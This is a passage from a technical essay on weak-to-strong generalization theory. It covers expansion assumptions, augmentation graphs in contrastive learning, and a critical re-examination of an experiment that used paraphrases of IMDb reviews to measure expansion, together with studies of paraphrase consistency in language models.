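HaoChen and colleagues expect much smaller values, because they think it exponentially unlikely that images of a husky and a cat produce the same view. That is plausible for those two classes, but less so for bath towels and pillows. Even if δ were 1%, δ/ρ² would be below 1 only if ρ exceeded 0.1. Some would also object that augmentations of different real images hardly ever coincide.

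The clusters need not match the classes. Dogs may form one cluster per breed, with no connections between breeds, provided that k is large enough for the embedding to represent every cluster. The probe then learns from true labels which clusters contain dogs. Wei and colleagues' theorem instead requires the examples within each class to be connected.

### The sampled graph

Like Wei and colleagues, HaoChen and colleagues make assumptions about the population, not the collected images, because a graph built from those images would have almost no edges. They also assume that some network in the hypothesis class reaches the lowest possible loss, so that network must be able to represent the eigenvectors.

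Li and Neuman (2025), in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, prove a version of this assumption for a special case. The original data lie on a smooth, connected, m-dimensional surface, and augmentation adds a little Gaussian noise. The graph joins augmented points within a certain radius of each other. If this radius shrinks slowly enough as the number of points n grows, the eigenvectors of the sampled graph approach smooth functions on the surface, and a network of moderate size can approximate smooth functions. Even at the best rate, the error falls slowly, like n^(−1/(m+4)) ignoring logarithms, so halving it on a ten-dimensional surface takes about 16,000 times as many points.

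Li and Neuman's graph also differs from the original in how it weights edges. HaoChen and colleagues use the same augmentation distribution to produce views and to weight edges, whereas Li and Neuman need the Gaussian that sets the weights to be much wider than the noise that produces the views. In a simulation with 4,000 points from a dumbbell shape, the first informative eigenvector identified the narrow neck when they kept the two scales apart, but did not when they made them equal. They argue that Gaussian noise can stand in for small shifts and rotations, but this argument doesn't cover tight crops, which are not small changes.

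### Shared views without weights

*Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains contrastive learning with a graph closer to the plain overlap rule. Its vertices are the training images, and an edge joins two images if they have any view in common. The theory starts from an encoder that satisfies the usual training objective, even though a classifier on its embeddings does little better than chance. This encoder gives all views of an image the same position and scatters the images evenly over a sphere without regard to class, so positive pairs coincide and unrelated images are well spread out.

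Shared views rule this out. If all views of an image have the same embedding, two images with a common view must have the same embedding too, and so must all images along a chain of common views. Two different cars can look almost identical once both have been cropped to a wheel. Wang and colleagues prove that the classification loss stays close to the contrastive loss when embeddings vary little within each class, and chains of shared views remove that variation. (The gap also includes a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of negative examples.)

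The chain argument needs perfect alignment, meaning that all views of an image have the same embedding. In the two-image example with ε = 0.01, the two-dimensional encoder gives identical embeddings to 98% of positive pairs and still places the private views of the two images at different points. When the shared view is rare, near-perfect alignment therefore does little to ensure that the two images' private views are embedded close together. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) extends the theory to imperfect alignment and relates it to the graph's eigenvalues, which depend on how often views coincide.

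Wang and colleagues also assume that augmentation never changes a label, which they consider likely for ordinary crops and colour changes. But the crop that connects two cars through a wheel can also create the false connection between cars and wheels that Kirichenko and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that strong augmentation can have this effect.

### Weights from the endpoints

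Lang and colleagues define robust expansion using a weighted graph called the example graph. Its vertices are the inputs, and neighbours x and x′ have an edge of weight P(x) · P(x′). They describe it as the graph that HaoChen and colleagues study, but its weights depend on how common the two inputs are, whereas HaoChen and colleagues' weights depend on how often augmentation connects them. If the inputs are the two original images, their edge has weight ¼ for every ε above zero and disappears when ε is zero.

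The example graph could instead have views as its inputs, with two views counted as neighbours if one image can produce both. In the two-image example, the edge between a private view and the shared view then has weight ¼ε(1 − ε) in both graphs, so the connection weakens as ε shrinks, as it should. But this works because the shared view is itself rare. If two common views seldom came from the same image, the edge between them would still be heavy in the example graph but light in the augmentation graph.

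The weights in the example graph serve to discount target points that a set reaches through only a few of its members. Robust expansion, used above for the ten reviews, lets an adversary discard up to a share η of the weight of U's edges. Formally, the robust size of U's neighbourhood in the target A is the smallest P(V | A) among all sets V that satisfy

w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U),

and (c, q, η)-robust expansion requires this size to exceed c · P(U | B) for every set U in the stated family that fills more than a share q of B.

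Suppose U consists of 100 good points and A of ten bad ones, all equally likely. Ninety-nine of the good points have the first bad point as their only neighbour, and the last good point neighbours all ten. Every point in A then has a neighbour in U, but only nine of the 109 edges, about 8%, lead to the other nine bad points. With η = 0.1 the adversary can discard all nine edges, which shrinks the robust neighbourhood to a tenth of A. This makes sense, because a student could lose the routes to those nine bad points by treating just one good point differently from its neighbours.

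The condition can also be hard to satisfy. Edges from U to points outside A count towards the total weight, so the adversary can discard all the edges to bad points if they carry less than a share η of that total. This can easily happen when the teacher makes few mistakes and good points are mostly neighbours of each other. Robust expansion also doesn't protect against rare augmentations if the vertices are original images, because the weights do not depend on ε.

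### When the labels come from a teacher

The linear-probe guarantee does not carry over to a student trained on pseudolabels. The guarantee is that some linear classifier on the embeddings is accurate, but finding that classifier requires true labels. Training on pseudolabels finds the classifier that best fits the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

Suppose five equally likely images of one class all share a single view, and the teacher mislabels one of them. A one-dimensional embedding maps all their views to the same point, so a linear student must give the five images the same label. The label that best fits the teacher's is the majority label, which is correct. A five-dimensional embedding separates the images, so the student can copy the teacher's labels exactly, including the wrong one. Increasing the embedding dimension k can only improve the ratio δ/ρ² for a probe trained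 on true labels, but it also gives a student more capacity to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

Conductance itself is still useful if one adds a requirement on the student's consistency. Consider the views of one class, with weights rescaled to add up to 1, and suppose that no edges leave the class. Suppose also that every set with at most half of the total weight has conductance at least φ. Let s be the share of views that the student labels wrongly, and γ the probability that it gives two views of one image different labels. An edge between a wrongly labelled and a correctly labelled view always joins different labels, so these edges have a weight of at most γ/2, counted in one direction. By the assumption on conductance, their weight is also at least φ times the smaller of s and 1 − s. Therefore

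min(s, 1 − s) ≤ γ / (2φ).

The student is therefore either right about nearly the whole class or wrong about nearly all of it. If the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's error rate is less than ½, the triangle inequality rules out the second case, and the student's error is at most γ/(2φ).

For two images of the same class with one shared view, φ is ε. A student that mislabels only the second image's private views has an error of (1 − ε)/2 and gives different labels to the two views in a fraction ε(1 − ε) of positive pairs. These values meet the bound exactly. At ε = 0.01, the student gives matching labels in about 99% of positive pairs but mislabels 49.5% of the views. So a weak connection helps only if the student's inconsistency is small compared with ε. The argument also needs the class to be connected. Lang and colleagues' theorem allows the class to split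 into groups, as the ten reviews did, provided that the good points in each group reach enough bad ones.

Lang and colleagues end by asking whether contrastive pretraining could help weak supervision more if it took the teacher's labels into account. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a discouraging result. It adds a second graph, whose edges join images with the same given label, and mixes it with the augmentation graph in proportions θ and 1 − θ. Correct labels for some of the images can improve the bound on the probe's error. With noisy labels, the bound is always lowest at θ = 0 or θ = 1, so mixing the two graphs never improves the bound over using the better one alone.

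The noise in this theorem is symmetric, meaning that a label is equally likely to change to any other class. This noise weakens the edges within classes and adds a weak edge between every pair of labelled images. With ten classes and 30% noise, the same-class part of the label graph falls to 44% of its original strength. Cui and colleagues also tested noise rates of up to 60% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and even with a tuned θ, joint training only slightly outperformed the better of the two separate methods.

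A teacher's systematic mistakes would distort the graph differently. The two-word rule would join all reviews containing "incredible" to each other with full weight, whether or not the reviewers liked the film. Cui and colleagues note that their framework extends to other patterns of noise, but in those patterns the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, whereas under the two-word rule it depends on the wording of the review.

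## Can paraphrases serve as the neighbours of a text?

The two-word rule's mistakes often depend on a review's wording, so paraphrasing the review can remove them. The rule labels "The ending is an incredible letdown" positive, correctly labels "The ending is a horrible letdown" negative, and abstains on "The ending is a huge letdown". All three sentences are negative and mean much the same. If they count as neighbours, a student model that treats them alike may correct the teacher's mistake on the first one. Lang and colleagues use paraphrases as neighbours to measure expansion on real film reviews.

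### From "same meaning" to a definite set

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) counts two passages as paraphrases if they mean the same, even when their wording and structure differ. Some of its examples qualify only in context. For instance, a sentence about a "club" may paraphrase one about a nightclub, unless the writer meant a sports club. A theorem needs a definite set N(x), so the definition of N(x) has to include or exclude each such case. In their experiment, Lang and colleagues define N(x) as the set of texts that can be sampled from a pretrained paraphrase model given x.

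Taken literally, that set is far too large. A language model gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, so unrestricted sampling can turn any review into any other. All reviews would then be neighbours, and no useful student would be consistent. One therefore has to limit the sampling, for example by letting the model choose only among the most likely next words. Setting a minimum probability for the whole text works less well, because long texts are always improbable. If a model gives each word of a 200-word paraphrase a probability of one half, the paraphrase as a whole has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

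The lenient version of consistency tolerates disagreement with a small share of neighbours, but it still needs a limit because it weights each neighbour by how common that text is among reviews, regardless of how likely the paraphrase model is to produce it.

Instructions to the generator can narrow the set too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes its paraphrasing method in unusual detail, though it used the paraphrases for a different purpose. Claude Opus 4.6, sampled at temperature 1.0, was told to write fluent English within 30% of the original length and to keep the exact meaning and the strength of every claim. Keeping the strength matters for sentiment, since "not the worst film of the year" can easily become "a decent film". But instructions only make bad paraphrases unlikely, and sampling at temperature 1.0 doesn't exclude any output.

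The theorems also require the neighbour relation to be symmetric, and paraphrasing with a model is not. A model asked to paraphrase a long complaint may well produce "Dreadful film", but it will almost never turn "Dreadful film" back into that complaint. One remedy is to count two texts as neighbours if the model can turn either into the other, although "Dreadful film" would then have a huge number of neighbours. Another is to count them as neighbours if the model can turn both into the same third text. Wei and colleagues define neighbouring images in this way, using crops and flips instead of a paraphrase model.

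Finally, the neighbours must be texts that could occur in the data. The theorems measure sets by their probability among real reviews, so a paraphrase that no reviewer would write adds nothing to expansion. Fluency is only a rough substitute for this requirement, because a polished rewrite of an angry, misspelt review is fluent but may not resemble anything people post.

### The teacher and the student

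The IMDb dataset contains 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive and half negative. The teacher in the experiment labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. It abstains on ties, including all reviews that contain neither word.

This teacher covers only 6% of the reviews, or about 1,000 negative and 500 positive reviews in a set of 25,000. Of these, it mislabels 11% of the negative reviews and 33% of the positive ones, which is only about 100 and 160 reviews respectively.

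The student is a linear probe on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model trained contrastively to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. Lang and colleagues trained the probe five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, and used the teacher's labels on the other 20% to decide when to stop. Many studies of weak supervision use true labels for this decision, which improves the results considerably but makes the test less realistic. Lang and colleagues did not tune the learning rate or the weight decay.

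### Making a neighbour in two steps

To estimate c, Lang and colleagues need a good neighbour for each bad review. They can't expect to find one among the collected reviews, so they built a neighbour oracle that generates one.

The paraphrase model first rewrites the review with the probability of "horrible" and "incredible" set to zero, so the teacher does not cover the resulting text. GPT-4 then paraphrases a randomly chosen sentence of this text and must include the word that makes the rule give the correct label. After each step, a classifier trained on true labels checks whether the text still belongs to the original class. If it does not, the procedure samples again.

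In Lang and colleagues' example, a reviewer calls watching a film "an incredible burden". The first step shortens this to "a burden", and the second produces "a horrible burden". This last version is a good point. The procedure can also run in reverse, from "horrible" to "incredible", so it is roughly symmetric. Two reviews are neighbours if they share a version without either word.

If we set consistency aside for now, expansion is measured for each trained student as the share of bad reviews whose rewritten version the student labels correctly, divided by the share of good reviews it labels correctly. The reported c is the lowest such ratio among the five students. A later part of the paper's theory concerns how well a sample estimates c.

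### Results on the covered reviews

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher D | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error E | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The values of D and E are described as the worst of the five runs. For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error, and the student corrects the teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the worst student is slightly less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can be used to distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it doesn't.

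The simple form of their theorem would give 0.09 for the negative class. The lower value of 0.05 comes from a tighter version, which for a consistent student is

E ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1)] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα).

With two classes, the earlier inequality E ≤ D + α − 2k becomes an equation. Here k is the share of covered points that are bad and that the student corrects. To get a lower bound on k, the simple theorem sets the share of good points labelled correctly at three quarters, while the tighter version calculates that share from E.

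Once D and α are known, the only unknown in the equation is k, which the bound estimates from the student's accuracy on the rewritten bad reviews. If we treat the figures in each column as coming from a single run, the student correctly labels about 82% of the rewritten negative reviews and 86% of the originals, and about 38% of the rewritten positive reviews and 41% of the originals. The bounds are close to the true errors because the student is about equally accurate on the original and rewritten reviews. This suggests that swapping one word has little effect on SentenceBERT's embeddings, whereas a student that sees only word counts learns the two-word rule itself.

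The preprint and the NeurIPS version give the same numbers, but the table's worst-run error of 0.04 is inconsistent with the others. Over the five runs, the student's accuracy on covered negative reviews averages 95.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The average error is therefore 4.5%, and with that much variation the worst run must have an error of at least 5%. The average and the worst-run error may come from different sets of reviews. Either way, the student's error is clearly below the teacher's 11%, but its worst run may be at or slightly above the bound.

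The averages also weaken the contrast between the two classes. On covered positive reviews, the student's average accuracy is 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, slightly above the teacher's 67.1%. The finding of no correction therefore applies to the worst run. When the bound exceeds the teacher's error, correction is not guaranteed, but it can still happen. With two classes and a difference this small, the experiment offers little evidence that the bound can distinguish success from failure.

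### Results on the uncovered reviews

The student also has to label the 94% of reviews on which the teacher abstains. Lang and colleagues bound its error there with two expansion factors. The first, c₁, says how far sets of uncovered reviews that the student gets wrong expand into the good points. The second, c₂, says how far sets that it gets right expand into the bad points. For a consistent student, and ignoring sets that are too small to matter, the bound is

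(D − c₂α) / [c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α].

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| c₁, mistakes to good points | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| c₂, correct labels to bad points | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's worst error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Random guessing would give an error of 0.5, so all of these values are informative. The student reaches an average accuracy of 81.8% over all test reviews, covered and uncovered, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of probe trained on true labels.

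The value of 0.16 may have an explanation other than a failure of reach. It means that when "horrible" is removed from the good negative reviews, the student gets them wrong only 0.16 times as often as it gets uncovered negative reviews wrong. Reviewers who wrote "horrible" probably disliked the film so much that the rest of the review still shows it, which makes covered reviews easier to classify than typical uncovered ones.

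The bound for this class is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. With the rounded figures from the table, the formula gives 0.35, but it would give 0.47 if the measured c₁ were 0.15 and 0.28 if it were 0.17. The theorem also applies only if the student's disagreement with the teacher, plus its share of inconsistent uncovered reviews, is below c₁(1 − α), which is 0.14 here in the most favourable case, where even the smallest sets expand. The disagreement alone is 0.12, so if more than about 2% of the uncovered negative reviews are inconsistent, the theorem guarantees nothing for them.

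### Wei and colleagues' condition on the same reviews

Wei and colleagues' theorem needs expansion in the opposite direction, from bad points to a larger set of good ones. Lang and colleagues restate the theorem for this comparison, and in their notation the expansion factor must exceed α/(1 − α).

For negative reviews, the measured factor is 0.17 and the theorem requires 0.12, so the condition holds. For positive reviews, the measured factor is 0.32 and the theorem requires 0.49, so the condition fails. A third of the covered positive reviews are bad points, and these would have to reach almost half of the good ones. Lang and colleagues' own theorem needs only c > 0, so it still applies, which they count as an advantage.

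The advantage is small in this case, because their bound of 0.37 does not guarantee an improvement on the teacher's 0.33 either. The measured 0.32 does not prove that the stricter condition is false, because the oracle supplies only one neighbour per review, and other paraphrases might reach parts of the target set that this one misses. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may hold for a different neighbourhood.

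### Neighbours built to cross the rule

An ordinary paraphrase of a negative review containing "incredible" would seldom contain "horrible". The oracle finds paraphrases that do because its instructions include the word "horrible". One might object that this assumes what the experiment was supposed to find.

The objection fails for plain expansion, because the definition requires only that a neighbour exist in the target set, and a directed search is a legitimate way to find one. Wei and colleagues also used a directed search to find misclassified neighbours among BigGAN's pictures.

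The objection is stronger against robust expansion, in which an adversary may discard a small share η of a set's links. Suppose the neighbours of a good negative review are spread over all negative reviews in proportion to their probability. Bad points make up about 0.8% of that class, so an adversary with η above 0.8% could discard every link to them, and the robust expansion would be zero. With η below 0.8%, the student has to be almost perfectly consistent. To keep the share of inconsistent points below a quarter, it could give different labels to a review and a random neighbour in no more than about one in 500 pairs.

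One could avoid this by restricting N(x) to rewrites that swap the rule's word. This puts all the links where the theorem requires them, but it also requires knowing the teacher's rule. If the teacher is a small language model, no list of words separates its correct labels from its mistakes, and one would have to sample paraphrases until the teacher's label changed. Paraphrases help most with teachers whose mistakes depend on wording. If a teacher misses sarcasm, its label may never change, because a faithful paraphrase of a sarcastic review is sarcastic too.

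### True labels in the filter

The classifier that filters the rewrites was trained on true labels, which weak-to-strong learning is supposed to do without. This is acceptable for checking a theorem, because measuring expansion within a class requires knowing the class, and a student never sees the rewrites during training.

Still, the filter hides how often paraphrasing changes the sentiment. If many candidate paraphrases failed the check, the unfiltered neighbourhood has poor label agreement, and a student that labels those candidates correctly will be inconsistent across neighbours. The rejection rate would arguably be as useful to know as c.

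The filter may also raise the measured expansion. It appears to be a linear probe on the same SentenceBERT embeddings that the student uses, with an error rate of 10.6%. A rewrite passes if this probe classifies it correctly, and it counts towards c if the student does too. Two linear probes on the same embeddings will tend to classify the same texts correctly, so the filter favours rewrites that the student gets right. A human judge, or a classifier built on a different model, would have less of this bias.

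### The missing inconsistency term

Lang and colleagues left out the term for the student's inconsistency when they computed the bounds, explaining that their goal was to give evidence that expansion is present. But the theorem guarantees nothing without consistency, and the omission makes every bound look better than it is.

For covered negative reviews, the tighter version of the theorem adds about 0.23 times the share of inconsistent reviews to the bound on the student's error. The bound rises from 0.05 to the teacher's error rate of 0.11 when 26% of these reviews are inconsistent. That share may be easy to exceed, because under the strict definition a review is inconsistent if even one of its paraphrases receives a different label. A film review of several hundred words has very many paraphrases, and if the review is near the student's decision boundary, one of them will probably cross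 it.

Embeddings can be quite sensitive to wording. *When Does Explicit View Routing Work?* (2026) describes a model that matches graphs with written descriptions. On one dataset, BACE, changing the form of a sentence moved its representation further than changing one of its facts. Adding paraphrases to the training data improved retrieval on this dataset by 0.14 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. SentenceBERT is a different kind of model, and contrastive training should make it less sensitive to wording. The similar accuracy on original and rewritten reviews also suggests this, but it compares only totals, so the student may still label a review and its rewrite differently.

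This gap would be easy to close, at least for the rewrites themselves. Lang and colleagues include the sampled neighbours in the published paper's supplementary material, so anyone could run the student on each pair and count the disagreements.

One defence against these criticisms is that the paper claims little. Its stated purpose in checking expansion is to show that the assumptions hold in the real world and that the bounds correlate with actual correction. It presents no training method that uses the oracle, and it acknowledges that five retrained students are only a heuristic for finding the worst-expanding set and that the experiments are limited in scope. This defence answers the complaints about directed search and true labels fairly well, but it does not make up for the missing term, because the bounds in the table can be compared with the student's error only if that term is small.

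### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have published a second measurement of paraphrase expansion, either with language models from 2025 or 2026 or with a teacher less artificial than the two-word rule. Later papers more often use the theorems to explain results. For example, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses them to argue that strict filtering of the teacher's labels can backfire, because the remaining covered examples become less like the uncovered ones. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) treats local consistency as the condition that lets a student correct pseudolabels from neighbouring points.

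The closest thing to a replication is a study of images. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) uses Lang and colleagues' formula to calculate c for a network that outlines cell nuclei in brain tissue. The resulting error bound is 0.32 and the observed error is 0.17, which the paper describes as reasonably close. The paper defines neighbours as points near each other in a feature space, so the result provides no evidence on whether paraphrases connect a language model's mistakes to its correct labels.

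## Why is expansion easier to defend for images than for text?

There is one published measurement of expansion for paraphrases and seemingly none for real photographs under crops and flips. The case for expansion in either kind of data therefore rests mostly on the properties of its transformations. Image transformations have two advantages over text edits. They can be arbitrarily weak, and applying them does not require understanding the input.

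### Weak transformations and short edits

A crop can keep 99%, 90% or 50% of a photograph. Rotation, brightness and blur also vary continuously in strength, and most photographs of dogs keep their label over a wide range of each. Combining these augmentations extends a neighbourhood's reach. A slightly cropped, slightly darkened mirror image of a dog still shows a dog, although nearly every pixel has changed. If strong crops begin to show only a car's wheel instead of the car, weaker crops can improve label agreement at the expense of some reach.

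Text offers no such control, because the shortest edit usually changes a whole word, and its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Deleting "not" from "The film is not a waste of time" reverses the review, whereas "I enjoyed every minute" keeps the sentiment without sharing a word with the original. If neighbours are texts that differ in at most a few words, N(x) includes the reversed review but not the rewrite, even when the limit is one word.

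Paraphrases avoid this problem because they define neighbours by meaning, but then a person or a model has to judge what each text means. Flipping a photograph requires no such judgement. If a paraphrase model gets the meaning of a review wrong, N(x) will include a text that doesn't mean the same thing as x.

Small changes can cause problems with images too, but usually of a different kind. A change too faint to see can make a classifier call a dog a cat, although the picture still shows a dog. Training can reduce this inconsistency in the student. Deleting "not" from a review, however, changes the true label, and training cannot fix that failure of label agreement.

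### Edits that reverse the label

Researchers have produced thousands of such edits to test classifiers. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDb reviews without making unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each review. One worker changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". Another changed "worst" to "wildest" and a three-star rating to eight stars.

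A linear classifier using only word frequencies, trained on 1,707 original reviews, labelled 80% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51% of the edited ones. The accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, fell from 87.4% to 82.2%. With 19,000 training reviews, BERT did better on both sets, but the gap was still about five points.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, make similar edits to ten datasets. The experts did not look at any model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. On IMDb, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it labelled both versions correctly for only 77.8% of the reviews. Human accuracy barely changed (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews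 were not simply harder to read.

For choosing a neighbourhood, the existence of these edits matters more than the scores. If a review and its edited version count as neighbours, they are false neighbours because their correct labels differ, and a student that labels both correctly is inconsistent at both. Better students do worse on the theorem's consistency term under this neighbourhood because they label more of these pairs correctly.

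There also seem to be many ways to reverse a review. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only 26% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews. Some of the edited reviews may be texts that no reviewer would write, since BERT could tell them from the originals 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Lang and colleagues' lenient version of the theorem weights neighbours by how common they are, so improbable ones matter little. But some reversals are common, since reviewers write both "a waste of time" and "not a waste of time".

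Newer models follow such edits better, though not all do. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) reports a test on messages that GPT-4 had edited to reverse their sentiment, some of them partly in Swahili. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose from 96% on the original messages to 98% on the reversed ones, while LLaMA-3-8B's fell from 78% to 35%. The GPT-4 models may have had an advantage on edits that GPT-4 wrote. Some of the reversals were also unclear, since human raters gave them an average clarity score of 0.79 out of 1.

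Puzzles are a harder case. The UNPUZZLES benchmark in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains puzzles made far easier by minimal changes in wording. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that when a small edit changes a familiar puzzle, models more often than not keep their old reasoning, so they are consistent across two puzzles that they should treat differently.

### How well text augmentations keep labels

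People who augment text for training mostly replace single words, translate sentences into another language and back, or ask a language model for a rewrite. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) compares these three methods on five datasets and reports a manual check of 500 sentences per method. The results below are for AskFm, a set of about 10,000 posts labelled as cyberbullying or not.

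| Method | Posts after augmentation | Label changes, bullying posts | Label changes, other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a dictionary (WordNet) | 623,000 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Words with similar embeddings (FastText) | 693,000 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Words filled in by BERT | 301,000 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Back-translation | 20,300 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewrites by a GPT-3 model | 200,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

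The zeros for GPT-3 are not comparable with the other figures, because the prompt included each post's label and an instruction to keep to it. In weak-to-strong learning, the only available label is the teacher's. That label is wrong for a bad point, so the model would be instructed to write a version that fits the wrong label.

Most of the label changes affect one class. A post often counts as bullying because of one or two words, so replacing a word can easily make it harmless, while a random replacement seldom makes a harmless post abusive. Similarly, positive film reviews lose their label more often than negative ones. An average over both classes would understate the problem for the more affected class.

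Even a 5% rate of label changes matters, because a post fails Wei and colleagues' separation condition if just one of its versions changes label. WordNet produced about 62 versions of each AskFm post. If each version of a bullying post had an independent 5% chance of losing its label, 96% of these posts would have at least one harmless version. The true share is probably lower, because label changes are likely to cluster on posts whose label depends on a single word. Back-translation is safer partly because it yields only one new sentence per intermediate language, which also limits its reach.

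One can filter the results by how similar BERT's embeddings of the old and new sentences are. With a threshold of 0.90 and all the word-replacement and back-translation methods combined, label changes fell to 0.4% for bullying posts on AskFm. But the filter also let through "what fowl growled at claw across the chinese year of the monkey?" as a version of a quiz question about the Chinese zodiac. The new question is still about an animal, so its label is unchanged, but nobody would ask it, so it adds nothing to expansion as a neighbour.

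Variety also matters, because a neighbour has to differ from the original in whatever misled the teacher. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) describes simple word edits as easy to compute but limited in vocabulary and liable to lose the meaning of complex sentences. Language models write more varied text, but they can introduce label errors when they also have to label individual words, as in tagging names.

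### Do language models treat paraphrases alike?

A neighbourhood with perfect label agreement is useless if the student labels paraphrases differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 language models for this problem. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question, discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then used GPT-4.1-mini again and a second model to check that the meaning had not changed. Human annotators judged that both questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. The tested models always chose their most likely output, so random sampling could not cause differences between answers.

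The table gives the share of questions for which a model gave conflicting answers to different wordings. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 3 32B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 30% | 35% | 33% |
| TruthfulQA | 21% | 26% | 36% |
| GSM8K | 15% | 16% | 34% |
| MATH-500 | 8% | 12% | 24% |

These shares correspond to I, the theorem's share of inconsistent points. Each question had only a few paraphrases, and testing more could only raise the shares. For comparison, an inconsistency of 26% was enough to cancel the guarantee for the covered negative IMDb reviews. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the conflicts. Sentiment is also probably more stable than factual recall, because a long review gives many clues to the same answer.

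Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Qwen 3 1.7B was equally accurate on TruthfulQA whether it was scored on its answer to the original wording or on its most common answer across wordings. But the two answers differed for 23% of the questions, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The SentenceBERT student had similar totals on original and rewritten reviews, but its predictions on individual reviews could have changed in the same way.

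Other tests gave similar results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models each multiple-choice question in six wordings, and they chose at least two different answers in 15–30% of cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) separates changes of vocabulary from changes of syntax. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, replacing words moved Mistral Large's score by 9.4 points, while changing the syntax moved it by 2.0. This is inconvenient because a rule about "incredible" stops applying to a review only when that word is replaced.

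These results may understate how consistent current systems are. The newest models that Faghih and colleagues tested date from spring 2025, and larger models and models that reason at length before answering were more consistent in their data. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that the stronger of four models handled paraphrases well.

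Expansion depends on the teacher being inconsistent, although inconsistency is a fault in a student. If a teacher gives every neighbour of a text the same label, no bad point has a good neighbour, and c is zero. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered a question wrongly in its original wording but correctly in at least one paraphrase. Counting these questions as answered raised a model's share of correct answers by 30 points in some cases. If such a model were the teacher, many of its mistakes would have good neighbours. That alone would not make c positive, because large sets of good points must also reach the mistakes. Still, it is promising to pair a small teacher whose answers change between paraphrases with a large student whose answers mostly stay the same. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen 3 model gave conflicting answers to 48% of the questions, three times the share for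 the largest.

### What gains from consistency training prove

Consistency training teaches a model to give an input and its augmentations the same label. FixMatch, a method for images by Sohn and colleagues (2020), uses the model's confident prediction on a lightly augmented picture as the label for a heavily augmented version. Unsupervised Data Augmentation, or UDA, by Xie and colleagues (2019), applies the same principle to text, using back-translation as one of its augmentations. Wei and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of why such methods work.

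Their success is only weak evidence of expansion in both kinds of data, because the theorem may not be what explains it. Augmentation can also raise accuracy without correcting a teacher's mistakes. In the hate-speech experiments, adding GPT-3's rewrites to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on AskFm from 91.1% to 92.7%, and back-translation raised it to 91.6%. Those models learned from human labels, so there were no teacher's mistakes to correct. The extra sentences presumably just helped the model generalize.

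The same can happen with pseudolabels. Suppose a teacher labels eight of ten reviews correctly, and paraphrases connect good reviews only to other good reviews. A student trained without a consistency penalty repeats the teacher's two mistakes and adds one of its own, on a good review. With the penalty, that review gets the same label as its neighbours, and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But the student is only as accurate as the teacher, and c is zero. To show that expansion contributed to the improvement, one would have to find that the penalty raises accuracy on the bad points in particular, and that these points have good neighbours.

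Students can also correct their teachers' errors without any consistency penalty. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which students improved on their teachers without adversarial training, which penalizes a model for changing its label under small perturbations, and adding it helped little. A pretrained student may already be consistent enough, so these results do not count against expansion. They do mean that the success or failure of consistency training is weak evidence about c.

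### Three kinds of text label

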